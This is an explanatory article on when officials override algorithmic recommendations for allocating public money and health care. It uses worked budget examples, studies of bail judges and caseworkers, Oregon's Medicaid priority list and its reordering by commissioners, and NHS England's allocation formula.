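# Human override of algorithmic recommendations in public funding and health policy

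## What a recommended allocation is and what counts as overriding it

Governments receive more claims for health and welfare money, places in services and scarce goods such as donor organs than they can meet. Many now use an algorithm (a funding formula, an optimisation model or a predictive score) to propose who should get what. This proposal is called a recommended allocation. In many public systems, a person or committee still makes the decision and has some discretion, meaning authority from law or policy to choose among options, so the final allocation may differ. An override is a decision to act differently from a recommendation that the decision-maker has seen.

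Overrides occur in very different settings. Commissioners in Oregon reordered a priority list of treatments for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Caseworkers in employment offices disregard predictions about which course would help a client, and some donor kidneys go to patients outside the ranked order. Whether an override does harm depends on what the algorithm's designers wanted it to achieve and on what the decision-maker knew that was missing from the algorithm's data.

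### Formulas, scores and optimisation models

A funding formula divides a fixed sum among regions in proportion to their weights, which a ministry sets using population, age, poverty or other factors it thinks drive need. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) uses the same arithmetic for groups of people who compete for a public service. Group i receives (wᵢ / Σw) × B, where B is the budget and w are the weights. A group with 40% of the total weight gets 40% of the budget, however large the other groups grow.

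To rank people or cases by score, staff or software compute a number for each one, such as a person's predicted chance of losing a home, and the service works down the list until the places run out. Suppose there are 100 places for three groups of 60, 80 and 60 people. Strict ranking serves everyone in the top group, half of the middle group and nobody in the bottom one. Giving the groups 50, 30 and 20 places would instead serve 83%, 38% and 33% of them. Under ranking, each person added to the top group slightly lowers the chance of a place for everyone in the middle group, while the top group loses nothing when the others grow. Moon and Guha show that the ratio between two subgroups' chances of getting a place can grow without limit under ranking as places become scarcer. Choosing between shares and ranks is therefore a large policy decision, which officials make before any override.

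An optimisation model searches for the division of a budget that produces the most of some benefit. In *How to do (or not to do)… health resource allocations*, Stuart, Fraser-Hurt and colleagues (2022) break such a model into an objective (the quantity to maximise or minimise), the decision variables that planners can change, and the constraints that the answer must satisfy. For a country with n health programmes, the variables are the programme budgets, and the problem is to maximise H(B₁, …, Bₙ) subject to B₁ + … + Bₙ ≤ C, where H is the population's health and C is the money available. Planners can add further constraints, such as a minimum budget for one programme or a minimum number of adolescents with controlled diabetes.

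An allocation is optimal only relative to an objective. Stuart and colleagues give the example of a limited stock of influenza vaccine. If the aim is to minimise deaths, it may be best to vaccinate people over 65, who die of influenza more often. If the aim is to minimise infections, and people under 65 do most of the transmitting, it may be better to vaccinate younger adults, whose immunity also protects some older people. Each allocation is optimal for its own objective, so a minister who rejects one in favour of the other is changing the objective rather than correcting an error in the model.

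### One budget, three programmes

Suppose a health ministry has $10m for three programmes and wants as many healthy years as possible. A healthy year costs $1,000 in programme A, $2,000 in B and $10,000 in C. A and B can each use at most $6m. The best plan, which the model recommends, funds the cheapest programme first: $6m to A buys 6,000 healthy years, the remaining $4m buys 2,000 from B, and C gets nothing, for a total of 8,000. Last year the ministry gave $3m to A, $3m to B and $4m to C, which bought 3,000 + 1,500 + 400 = 4,900 healthy years. A manager who sees the model's recommendation and repeats last year's split anyway gives up 3,100 healthy years.

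Now suppose the manager has private information, meaning facts she knows and the algorithm does not. Programme A has lost half its nurses and can spend only $3m this year, so anything above that goes unspent. The model's split now yields 3,000 healthy years from A and 2,000 from B. If the manager overrides it with a 3/6/1 split, the ministry gets 3,000 + 3,000 + 100 = 6,100 healthy years.

| Split of $10m (A/B/C) | Healthy years if A can spend $6m | Healthy years if A can spend only $3m |
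|---|---|---|
| Model's split, 6/4/0 | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| Last year's split, 3/3/4 | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Manager's override, 3/6/1 | 6,100 | 6,100 |

The manager moves the money in both columns. This saves 1,100 healthy years if she is right about A and loses 1,900 if she is wrong. If nobody can shift funds later in the year, she should therefore be about 63% sure she is right (1,900 divided by 3,000) before she moves the money.

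A different objective or constraint would change the calculation again. If the ministry has promised C's patients at least $1m, and A can spend its full $6m, the best split is $6m for A, $3m for B and $1m for C. This yields 7,600 healthy years, 400 fewer than without the promise. Many people would accept that loss. To justify moving still more money from B to C without such a promise, the ministry would have to value a healthy year in C at more than five times a healthy year in B, because it costs five times as much.

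The cost of gaining a year of healthy life usually changes with how much a programme spends. In a hypothetical example from Stuart and colleagues, spending $10m entirely on treatment leaves 2,250 people with a disease. Moving $1m to prevention lowers the number to 2,200, and an even split lowers it to 1,900, but moving more than that to prevention raises it again. A computer can search for the best split across dozens of programmes, but someone first has to estimate how each programme's results change with spending. A manager who knows that a clinic cannot hire staff may know more about this for one programme than the modellers do.

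### Risk and benefit of treatment

A score often predicts something other than the quantity needed to make the decision. A risk score predicts how likely a bad outcome is, but the benefit of a service is how much it would improve a person's outcome compared with not receiving it. Suppose there are two jobseekers and one place on a course. The first jobseeker has an 80% chance of staying out of work for a year, which the course would lower to 78%. The second has a 50% chance, which it would lower to 30%. Ranking by risk gives the place to the first jobseeker and lowers their chance of staying out of work by 2 percentage points, whereas ranking by benefit gives it to the second and lowers theirs by 20.

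Statisticians write Y(0) for a person's outcome without the service and Y(1) for the outcome with it. A ranking by risk sorts people by E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without the service given their characteristics X. A ranking by benefit sorts them by E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the expected difference the service makes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that the first expression gives only one of the two terms needed to calculate the second.

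American unemployment insurance shows that a model can predict who will claim benefits longest without identifying whom services will help most. Since 1994 the states have ranked new claimants by their predicted chance of using up their benefits, and have sent those at the top to compulsory re-employment services until the places run out. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports that a 2003 evaluation by Black, Smith, Berger and Noel in Kentucky, where claimants received a score from 1 to 20, found that the services shortened claims by 2.2 weeks on average. Kentucky's model forecast claims better than earlier models in other states, but the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the services shortened it, as Liu and colleagues recount.

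There are still good reasons to rank people by risk. Sometimes a forecast is enough, as when someone who knows what umbrellas do only has to know if it will rain to decide whether to carry one. Similarly, if emergency cash nearly always prevented homelessness, it would be enough to predict who would become homeless without it. A government may also want to serve the worst-off first even where they gain less, and accuracy statistics can't settle whether it should. Benefit is also hard to estimate, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the service.

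*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) compares ranking people by risk with ranking them by estimated benefit, using data from five randomised trials: capital grants for very poor households in India, job training in the United States, small school classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches, and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to gain somewhat more, though with wide margins of error, and in the job-training trial the gain did not vary with risk. With only the information available before treatment, ranking by benefit clearly beat ranking by risk in just the Tennessee trial. When the researchers let the model see part of the outcomes in advance, to imitate a far better predictor, ranking by benefit won in all five. Where ranking by benefit worked, a policymaker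 would usually have had to give a person at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times the weight of a person at the 25th to prefer the risk ranking. An official who sets a risk score aside because "this client won't gain from it" therefore has a sound argument, but will often have little evidence that it applies to that client.

### Departing from a recommendation, and misapplying one

Writers on the subject use their terms loosely. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022), a paper on designing advice for people who only partly follow it, lists discretion, overriding and deviation as names for the same phenomenon. It helps to distinguish the different things these terms can mean.

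Non-use means that an official does not read the recommendation, so it cannot affect the decision. Decision records alone cannot distinguish non-use from override, because in both cases the decision can differ from the recommendation. An unread recommendation will also sometimes match the decision by chance. The distinction matters when trying to change what officials do, because a better on-screen explanation has no effect on officials who never open the recommendation.

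In the familiar form of override, a caseworker accepts the tool in general but sets it aside for one client. A body with authority over the whole system can instead reorder the entire list, as Oregon's commissioners did, which changes the prospects of people whose cases no one has reviewed individually. Partial or slow adoption is harder to spot because the recommendation formally stays in force. A ministry that moves only halfway from last year's 3/3/4 to the model's 6/4/0 spends 4.5/3.5/2 and gets 6,450 healthy years, if A has the nurses it needs. Each year the ministry stays at that halfway point, it loses 1,550 healthy years. It may have reasons to move slowly, since C's clinics will still have staff and patients after one budget round.

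An official can also err through deference, which means following a recommendation without checking whether it fits the case. The manager who approves 6/4/0 without asking whether A can spend the money has not overridden the recommendation, but the ministry loses 1,100 healthy years that the manager would have saved by calling to check.

The remaining kind of misapplication is using a score for a purpose its designers did not intend. In Cook County, Illinois, courts had a score for how likely a defendant was to miss a court date or commit a new offence if released without conditions. For a time, the county also used thresholds on this score to recommend supervised release, which there meant electronic monitoring. The score does not measure whether monitoring helps. Liu and colleagues estimated that the effect of supervision on missed court dates differed considerably in size between racial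 groups, a difference that a risk threshold cannot reflect. A similar problem occurs in health care, where providers and insurers choose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. They use costs because these appear in billing records, while no database records need directly. Sick people who seldom see a doctor therefore get low scores, because little is spent on their care.

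### When an override is good

An override is good if it produces a better outcome than the recommendation would have. Suppose the manager pays out 3/6/1 when A could in fact have spent its full $6m. She gets 6,100 healthy years, more than last year's 4,900, but the override is still bad because the recommendation would have produced 8,000. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a paper on statistical method, therefore distinguishes the performance of the person alone, the person with the recommendation, and the algorithm alone.

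Laboratory researchers usually test people with advice that is clearly right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 such experiments, most of them with novices. They define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice, under-reliance as rejecting right advice, and appropriate reliance as telling the two kinds of advice apart and acting on the difference. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also checks what each person thought before seeing the advice. Without that check, someone who would have given the same answer anyway would appear to have relied on the advice.

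An override rate contains none of this information, as a study of bail decisions shows. American bail law makes judges' decisions easier to evaluate because it gives them a single aim, to release most defendants while keeping missed court dates and new arrests low. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 62 judges in a large city who saw a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. For each judge, the researchers compared the rate of misconduct among released defendants with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of people. Holding that share fixed separates judges who rank defendants differently from judges who are only stricter or more lenient. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% made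 overrides no better than random ones. The judges who did better than the algorithm and those who did worse overrode at similar rates, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so an auditor who had only the override rates could not have distinguished the two groups.

The poor average fits wider evidence that people who receive recommendations often make worse decisions than they would by always following them, as *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) notes. But the bail study is also evidence against banning overrides, since a ban would have made the best judges' decisions worse.

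That result required an estimate, because nobody can observe whether detained defendants would have missed a court date if released. Angelova and colleagues made the estimate using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges release almost everyone below a given score, and the outcomes of those defendants indicate how similar defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

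Budget decisions have the same gap, but worse. A ministry sets one budget a year and cannot observe what would have happened under the other split. Where officials decide many separate cases, a ministry can choose at random which cases come with a recommendation, the design that *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* proposes. For a whole budget, evaluators have to rely on a model's estimate. This may well be the model that officials overrode, in which case the estimate will miss whatever private information prompted the override.

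Three terms describe how people misjudge recommendations. Algorithm aversion means relying less on an algorithm than on a person or oneself, even when the algorithm is at least as accurate. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) traces the term to Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015. Automation bias means giving an automated recommendation more weight than its accuracy or other evidence warrants. Selective adherence means following a recommendation mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. Algorithm aversion and automation bias can occur in the same office. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that people discount accurate recommendations and rely on inaccurate ones.

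### Officials with aims of their own

An official may understand the recommendation, believe it, and still want a different allocation, a case that none of these terms covers. Economists call this an agency problem. The legislature or ministry (the principal) sets the aim and depends on officials (its agents) to carry it out, but the officials may pursue aims of their own.

Behncke and colleagues report that when researchers asked caseworkers in Swiss employment offices for their primary goal with low-skilled jobseekers, about 40% named improving the client's personal situation, 35% a lasting return to work, and 25% a rapid return to work. Swiss unemployment insurance law puts rapid return well ahead of lasting return and gives no weight to personal wellbeing, so about three in four caseworkers put another goal ahead of the law's main aim. Caseworkers also tend to care less than taxpayers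 do about programme costs, and offices differ widely in how they apply the legal sanctions for people who do not look hard enough for work.

This makes it harder to judge whether an override was good. A caseworker who sends a despondent client to a confidence-building course, instead of the programme with the best predicted job chances, may achieve her own aim but not the law's. An evaluator who measures only months in work will count her choice as a mistake. It may be one, but it may also reflect a disagreement about what employment offices are for. A prediction model can't settle that disagreement, though a legislature can. The bail study avoided this difficulty only because the law allowed the judges one aim.

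A recommendation system is partly a remedy for the agency problem, since it applies one stated objective in every office. How well it works as a remedy depends on how much discretion staff keep. The American system for the unemployed automatically refers people from the top of the list. This ensures equal treatment across offices but ignores what caseworkers learn in interviews about a client's motivation and personality, and Behncke and colleagues warn that staff who feel like a computer's subordinates may lose interest in the work. A system that only informs lets caseworkers use what they know, but they can also ignore the system, as those in a 2005 Swiss experiment did. Even an advisory system can look like a first step towards control. From 1994 to 1999, Canada developed one that left caseworkers full discretion, but they saw it as a threat to their jobs, officials worried about data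 security, and the project ended before anyone had tried the system in the field.

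## Oregon's Medicaid priority list and the commissioners who reordered it

Oregon's commissioners overrode a ranking produced by their own formula. The ranking was part of a reform that followed the death of Coby Howard, a seven-year-old on Medicaid who needed a bone marrow transplant that the programme no longer covered. He died in December 1987. *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* (Perry and Hotze, 2011) recounts how John Kitzhaber, a state senator who had worked as an emergency doctor, responded to the public anger. He argued that thousands of poor Oregonians could not get even basic care, and that this mattered more than restoring transplant coverage.

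Senate Bill 27 would open Medicaid to everyone with an income below the federal poverty line, about 120,000 more people, and limit the cost by paying only for treatments ranked high enough on a list. The legislature created the Health Services Commission in 1989 to write the list. Its eleven members, all volunteers, were five doctors, a public health nurse, a social services worker and four consumers of health care. The law required them to rank services by their comparative benefit to the whole population served, but let them choose the method. Elderly, blind and disabled people and children in state care kept their existing benefits, so the ranking would mostly apply to poor families and working-age adults.

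### The computed list of May 1990

The commission started work in September 1989 and owed the legislature a list by the following March. According to *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* (2007), its members found no earlier ranking to borrow from. They chose to rank condition-treatment pairs, such as appendicitis with removal of the appendix, because a treatment is only effective or ineffective for some particular condition. Each pair received a score:

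cost of the treatment / (net benefit × years the benefit lasts)

Net benefit is the improvement in a patient's quality of life, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (good health). The score for each pair of condition and treatment is therefore roughly the price of a healthy year, and the pairs with the lowest price ranked highest. A ministry that funds the cheapest healthy years first has the same objective as this ranking.

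Oregonians read about the resulting list on 2 May 1990. It had about 2,000 entries and raised the prospect that Medicaid would pay for tooth caps but not for emergency appendicitis surgery. David Hadorn, a doctor who had advised the commission, published the figures behind this comparison in 1991. Capping a tooth cost $38.10 and improved quality of life by 0.08 for four years, or 0.32 healthy years at about $119 each. Appendicitis surgery cost $5,744 and improved quality of life by 0.97 for 48 years, or 46.6 healthy years at about $123 each. The tooth cap ranked 371st and the operation 377th.

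The ranking is correct on those figures, because the price of one operation buys about 150 tooth caps, which together yield 48 healthy years, slightly more than the operation does. Like most people, the commissioners did not consider this a good reason to leave someone with appendicitis untreated.

In *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991), the Oregon Health Services Commission explained why it dropped the formula. After repeated tests, its members decided that a ranking by cost and benefit did not capture the values people had expressed at public meetings. The formula also could not rank education and much preventive care. These services do not treat a diagnosis, so nobody could supply outcomes with and without treatment comparable to those for the other entries. The legislature extended the deadline, and the commission developed a second method.

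### The method of 1991

The new method removed cost from the formula. It sorted services into 17 categories, ranked them by net benefit within each category, and then let the commissioners move individual services on the list.

| Rank | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acute and fatal; treatment brings full recovery | Appendicitis surgery |
| 2 | Maternity and most newborn care | Obstetric care |
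| 3 | Acute and fatal; treatment prevents death without full recovery | Bacterial meningitis |
| 4 | Preventive care for children | Immunisation |
| 5 | Chronic and fatal; treatment lengthens and improves life | Type 1 diabetes |
| 6 | Reproductive services | Contraception |
| 7 | Comfort care for the dying | Palliative therapy |
| 8 | Preventive dental care | Fluoride |
| 9 | Proven preventive care for adults | Mammograms |
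| 10 | Acute, not fatal; return to previous health | Treatment of tooth decay |
| 11 | Chronic, not fatal; treated once | Hip replacement |
| 12 | Acute, not fatal; no full return to previous health | Dislocated elbow |
| 13 | Chronic, not fatal; treated repeatedly | Migraine |
| 14 | Clears up by itself; treatment speeds recovery | Nappy rash |
| 15 | Infertility services | In-vitro fertilisation |
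| 16 | Less effective preventive care for adults | Bowel examination under age 40 |
| 17 | Little or no improvement | Viral warts |

To rank the categories, each commissioner weighted three attributes from 0 to 100: value to society, value to a person who needs the service, and importance to a basic package of care. They then rated every category from 1 to 10 on each attribute. Staff multiplied each rating by its weight, added the results and averaged the totals across the eleven commissioners. In the commission's example, a member rates infertility services 10 for value to the individual, 2 for value to society and 1 for basic care. If that member had weighted those attributes at 20, 40 and 40 respectively, the category would have scored 200 + 80 + 40 = 320 out of a possible 1,000. The commissioners could compare ratings and argue before settling on their final scores.

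The three attributes grouped 13 values that a citizens' organisation, Oregon Health Decisions, had drawn from 47 community meetings. The values included cost-effectiveness and community compassion. Most attendees were health professionals, and Medicaid patients and the uninsured poor were under-represented.

Staff then wrote a program to assign pairs to categories. It classified a condition as fatal if at least 1% of untreated patients would die of it. The commissioners reviewed the output and changed some assignments on their professional judgement, so they were already overriding an algorithm before the final step.

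Within a category, the order depended on net benefit:

net benefit = Σ pᵢ(treated) × qᵢ − Σ pᵢ(untreated) × qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that a patient is in outcome i five years after the condition begins, and qᵢ is the quality of life in that outcome. The outcomes were death, return to the former state of health, and up to three impaired states. Oregon's doctors and other providers estimated the probabilities from experience, because the commission found few conclusive studies of treatment and little evidence about untreated patients.

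*Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (1992), an appendix to a congressional evaluation of the plan, describes the telephone survey that produced the quality scores. Interviewers made about 4,500 calls in early 1990 and completed 1,001 interviews. They asked people to score 23 symptoms and six sets of limitations on daily life from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). The average answers became deductions from a perfect score of 1, such as 0.055 for wearing glasses, 0.455 for trouble with alcohol or drugs, and 0.560 for being confined to bed or to a wheelchair that someone else controls.

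This example uses a hypothetical lung disease, with invented probabilities and Oregon's real deductions. Those deductions are 0.318 for trouble breathing, 0.062 for limits on recreation, and 0.373 for needing a walker or a self-controlled wheelchair.

| Outcome after five years | Quality of life | Chance if treated | Chance if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| Former state of health | 1 | 70% | 20% |
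| Trouble breathing, limited recreation | 1 − 0.318 − 0.062 = 0.620 | 20% | 0% |
| Trouble breathing, walker or wheelchair | 1 − 0.318 − 0.373 = 0.309 | 0% | 30% |

Treated patients score 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.620 = 0.824 on average, and untreated patients score 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.309 = 0.293. The net benefit is the difference, 0.531. The pair would rank above any other in its category with a smaller net benefit.

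That number depends heavily on how the interviewers asked their questions. Oregon adapted its survey from the Quality of Well-Being Scale, which Robert Kaplan and colleagues had developed in California. In the Californian version, needing a walker or self-controlled wheelchair lowered a person's score by only 0.060. With the Californian deductions, the net benefit of the same treatment falls to 0.43. The congressional appendix attributes the gap to the design of the questions. Oregon's respondents rated the walker by itself against the best possible health, but for most other limitations the analysts used the difference between the ratings of a longer and a shorter list of problems.

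In the last step, the commissioners went through the draft and moved any items that seemed out of place. They called this a test of "reasonableness" and considered how common each condition was, how well treatment worked, the effect on public health, and the costs of treating and of not treating. Where treatment for a severe disease ranked above a way to prevent it, they swapped the two. The final list had 709 entries.

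### How far the commissioners changed the order

The Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's research agency, concluded that the list's order ultimately depended on the commissioners' judgement. *OTA Releases Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992) attributes this to there being too little evidence to rank all health services scientifically. The commission had described net benefit as second in importance only to the service categories, but the agency found in an appendix that net benefit had little influence on the final position of a condition-treatment pair.

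The Health Services Commission's *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List* reports that a computer sorted the list Oregon eventually put into force in 1994, and the commissioners then adjusted about 75% of its lines by hand. This figure does not show how far the lines moved, since an adjusted line may have shifted by one place or several hundred, and moving one line also shifts its neighbours.

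In *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996) measured how closely successive lists followed cost-effectiveness. They compared each list's order with the order implied by Oregon's own cost and benefit data, and separately with economists' published estimates. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

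| List | Correlation with Oregon's own data | Correlation with published estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | +0.99 | −0.08 |
| 1991 | +0.06 | +0.39 |
| 1992 | −0.05 | +0.25 |
| 1993 | −0.03 | +0.24 |

The 1990 list was almost exactly what the formula produced. By 1991 the list was nearly unrelated to Oregon's data, even though the commissioners said they had considered the cost-benefit ratio during the reasonableness test.

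More surprisingly, the order the commissioners reached through categories and judgement was closer to economists' published estimates than the 1990 list, which they had computed to rank treatments by cost-effectiveness. If the published estimates were more accurate than the commission's, the override made the list more cost-effective, even though the commission had abandoned that objective. The evidence is limited, because economists had studied only some of the treatments and a correlation of 0.39 is modest. It is also limited because no one observed how healthy Oregonians would have been under the 1990 list.

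### The rule of rescue and the quality of the data

Hadorn thought the first list had failed because of its objective. He appealed to the rule of rescue, the ethicist Albert Jonsen's term for people's sense that they must save an identified person whose life is in visible danger, even if the same money would do more good elsewhere. If a formula adds up benefits, enough tooth caps can outweigh a life, and Hadorn argued that the public would not accept this. David Eddy, a doctor who specialised in evaluating treatments, argued in the same year that Oregon's data and calculations were faulty. In his view, the episode was a poor test of cost-effectiveness analysis, and better estimates might have produced an acceptable list.

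The correlations support Eddy. The ranking had a +0.99 correlation with Oregon's data but no relation to the published evidence, so either Oregon's estimates or the economists' were badly wrong. Oregon had assembled its estimates for some 2,000 entries in a matter of months. Hadorn's own figures also look suspicious, because they imply that 376 entries ranked above appendicitis surgery, each costing about $123 or less per healthy year, when economists' estimates for medical treatments commonly run to thousands of dollars. If those costs had been right, Oregon could have afforded all of these treatments and the surgery, and their order would hardly have mattered.

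The survey also had problems. Permanently suffering blackouts, seizures or coma lowered the health score by only 0.114, while stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea lowered it by 0.370. About 38% of respondents gave at least one logically inconsistent answer, such as rating a symptom above the best possible health. Among people at or below the poverty line, whose care the list would determine, the share was half. The commission kept all the answers, arguing that removing the inconsistent ones changed the averages little and would have made the sample less representative.

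The Office of Technology Assessment tested the effect of errors in the weights by correcting them and ranking the pairs again. Only 49 of the 709 pairs moved by ten lines or more, and none crossed the cutoff between covered and uncovered treatments. This suggests that the errors had little effect under the 1991 method, which ranked pairs by category first and used the weights only to order pairs within each category. The 1990 formula used the weights in every comparison, so the check cannot rule out the survey as a cause of the first list's problems.

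Better data would not have removed the problem Hadorn described. If a tooth cap really cost $76, its healthy years would cost about $238 each and appendicitis surgery would rank well above it. But some other cheap treatment with a small benefit would still outrank some expensive operation that saves lives, because a ranking by price per healthy year does not reflect how much each patient gains. The commissioners next put treatments that save people from sudden death at the top, rather than collecting better estimates and running the formula again, which also fits his explanation.

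The rest of the commissioners' ranking fits the rule of rescue less well. They placed immunisation above treatment for chronic fatal diseases, and during the reasonableness test they moved prevention above the treatment of severe illness. The children saved by a vaccine cannot be identified, so a commission guided only by the rule of rescue would have done the opposite. Eddy's explanation therefore better explains why the 1990 list was strange. Hadorn was probably right that a more accurate list would also have met resistance, though rescue was only one of the values that the formula left out.

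Critics argue that officials should not follow the rule of rescue, because patients who are still unidentified are just as real and will be identifiable once they fall ill. Kitzhaber had made much the same point about the thousands without basic care while the public was thinking of Coby Howard. A defender can answer that abandoning a known person harms a community in a way that a count of healthy years does not measure, and Oregonians had named compassion as a value at their meetings.

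### Who controlled the list

The commission controlled the order of the list, and the legislature decided how far down to fund it. Kitzhaber explains in *The Oregon Health Plan* that independent actuaries priced every element of the list before legislators set the budget. Legislators could move the funding line but could not reorder the entries. To cover one popular treatment just below the line, they would also have had to pay for everything ranked between the two. They proposed to cover 587 of the 709 pairs in the first version.

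Doctors had less say. Medicaid would always pay for a diagnosis, but the rank of the condition-treatment pair determined whether it paid for treatment. The plan protected doctors from legal liability for withholding necessary care that ranked below the funding cutoff. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this use of the rankings the list's main weakness, because a single pair could include patients with very good and very poor prospects. A doctor might know that one patient was far more likely than average to benefit, but that did not change the pair's rank. The agency doubted that a finer ranking would be workable. It also expected "gaming" and warned the state against relying on the list to contain costs.

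Oregon needed a federal waiver to depart from Medicaid's national rules. In August 1992 the federal health department refused it on the grounds that the ranking conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act. The department objected that the quality-of-life scores treated life with a disability as worth less than life without one.

The net-benefit formula could rank one treatment below another that saved just as many lives because it left survivors disabled. Suppose two treatments each save 60 of every 100 patients, all of whom would otherwise die. If the survivors of the first return to their former health, its net benefit is 0.60. If the survivors of the second need a walker or wheelchair, each counts as 0.627 of a full success, and its net benefit is 0.38. The formula did not mark down patients who were already disabled, because it counted a return to their former health as full success.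 The Office of Technology Assessment had judged the list, with the funding line at 587, to be neither irrational nor discriminatory, but it could only advise Congress.

The commission removed the survey scores, and the computer now sorted treatments by how well they prevented death and by cost. The commissioners then made their adjustments. The federal government approved the plan in 1993, and it began in February 1994. According to Tengs and colleagues, the final list ranked treatments mainly by improvement in five-year survival and by human judgement. The federal refusal had changed the objective used to rank all treatments, but the commissioners could still move individual ones.

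Federal officials also had to approve changes to the funding line. When Oregon revised the list in 1997, they withheld approval until May 1998, according to Health Economics Research's *Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Reform Demonstration*. The evaluation found that the need for state and federal approval had made the list a cumbersome tool for controlling the budget, one of its original purposes.

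The commission later returned to a scoring formula. The State of Oregon's *Prioritization Methodology* describes how it adds points for a treatment's effect on healthy life, on suffering and on the wider population, with extra points for vulnerable groups and, in two categories, for preventing complications. The formula then multiplies the total by the category's weight, the treatment's effectiveness and the need for the service. Cost, which had dominated the 1990 formula, is now used only to break ties. The commissioners still adjust the results by hand.

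### The end of coverage by rank

The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project* notes that the funding line has not moved since 2012. The list now limits coverage less than it once did. Since January 2023, Oregon has covered all medically necessary care for members under 21, regardless of its rank. For adults, the state pays for the first 470 of the list's 641 lines in 2026.

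The federal government renewed Oregon's waiver in September 2022, but it requires the state to give up, by 1 January 2027, the part that permits coverage by rank. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Notice of Intent* (2026), published in April with a draft plan, Medicaid's general categories of service will then define what is covered, and the state and its contracted health plans will approve or refuse treatment within them according to medical necessity. The list will remain as clinical guidance. For example, a note that now places weight-loss surgery on line 317 for certain patients will instead describe the surgery as medically necessary for them.

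In 2025 the Health Evidence Review Commission, which took over the list after 2011, reviewed the treatments below the funding line and identified those it considers medically necessary. The state will cover these treatments and estimates that doing so will raise its payments to health plans by 0.7%. That increase is small given how much argument the funding line provoked, but most of the 171 unfunded lines may have been cheap or rarely needed treatments.

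Some people who worked with the list wanted to keep it. COHO's *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon’s Prioritized List* (2025), from a group that represents health plans, reports one participant's fear that politicians, rather than doctors and other providers, would now decide coverage. The draft plan gives some reason to doubt this, because the commission will continue to write the clinical criteria. A bill based on the work group's recommendations failed in the 2026 legislative session, and the state went ahead through administrative rules and new contracts.

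Under the April draft, Oregon was to submit its final plan on 30 June 2026 and the necessary amendments to its federal agreement by 1 October. Federal officials then have 90 days to review them, which leaves almost no spare time before the deadline. From January, a patient who appeals a refusal will argue about medical necessity, and the treatment's former position above or below the funding line will no longer decide the case.

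## Health budgets in England and in national HIV programmes

In England, officials accept the formula that calculates each area's share of the health budget, but they move areas towards their shares slowly, so the amounts they pay out differ from the formula's. Sudan and Belarus used a computer model to find the best split of their HIV budgets, then shifted their spending part of the way towards it.

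NHS England, which oversees the English health service, divides most of its money among 36 integrated care boards. These local bodies buy hospital, mental health and community care for everyone registered with a GP (a family doctor) in their area. The Advisory Committee on Resource Allocation, an independent group of academics, GPs, managers and public health experts, recommends the formula that sets each board's target budget. According to NHS England's *Technical guide to allocation formulae and convergence for 2026/27 allocations* (2025), the committee's remit covers only the targets, and NHS England decides how quickly budgets move towards them.

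### How the English formula sets a target

Each board's target is the national budget multiplied by the board's share of England's weighted population. Analysts calculate the weighted population by adjusting the number of registered patients for need and local costs. The formula measures only relative need, so if everyone in England became sicker at the same rate, no board's target would change.

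Analysts estimate need from the care people have already used. For hospital care, they took everyone registered with a GP in April 2018 and added up the cost of each person's hospital stays, outpatient appointments and emergency visits over the following year. Earlier diagnoses and age were the strongest predictors of those costs. The average modelled cost ranged from £195 for a man in his early twenties to £2,682 for a man of 85 or over. The analysts apply these estimates to the patients of every GP practice in England and add up the results for each board.

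People also use more care where more is available. The statistical model therefore includes measures of supply, such as travel time to hospitals and the number of beds, to separate the effect of supply from that of illness. When analysts calculate the weights, they set every area's supply to the national average, so an area does not lose money when a shortage of beds limits how much care its patients use. This correction does not account for sick people who use little care for other reasons. The model treats their low use as low need. American scores that select patients for extra care by their predicted medical costs have the same weakness.

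General hospital care makes up 60% of the need estimate for core services, mental health 14%, community services 11.4%, prescribing 8.7%, maternity 4.1% and some primary care 1.8%. This estimate determines 89.8% of the need part of the formula. The other 10.2% depends on avoidable deaths, those that public health measures or timely treatment could have prevented. Analysts then adjust for costs that boards cannot avoid, such as expensive staff and land in London, long ambulance journeys, small remote hospitals, and interest on privately financed buildings.

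### The uniform increase of December 2012

The share for avoidable deaths goes back to a dispute over an earlier formula. In 2012, as England prepared to hand local health budgets to 211 clinical commissioning groups led by GPs, the advisory committee proposed a "fair shares" formula that used patients' diagnoses to estimate need. The NHS Commissioning Board (now NHS England) rejected the recommendation, according to Pulse Today, a publication for GPs. The board gave every group 2.3% more than its share of the previous year's local budgets.

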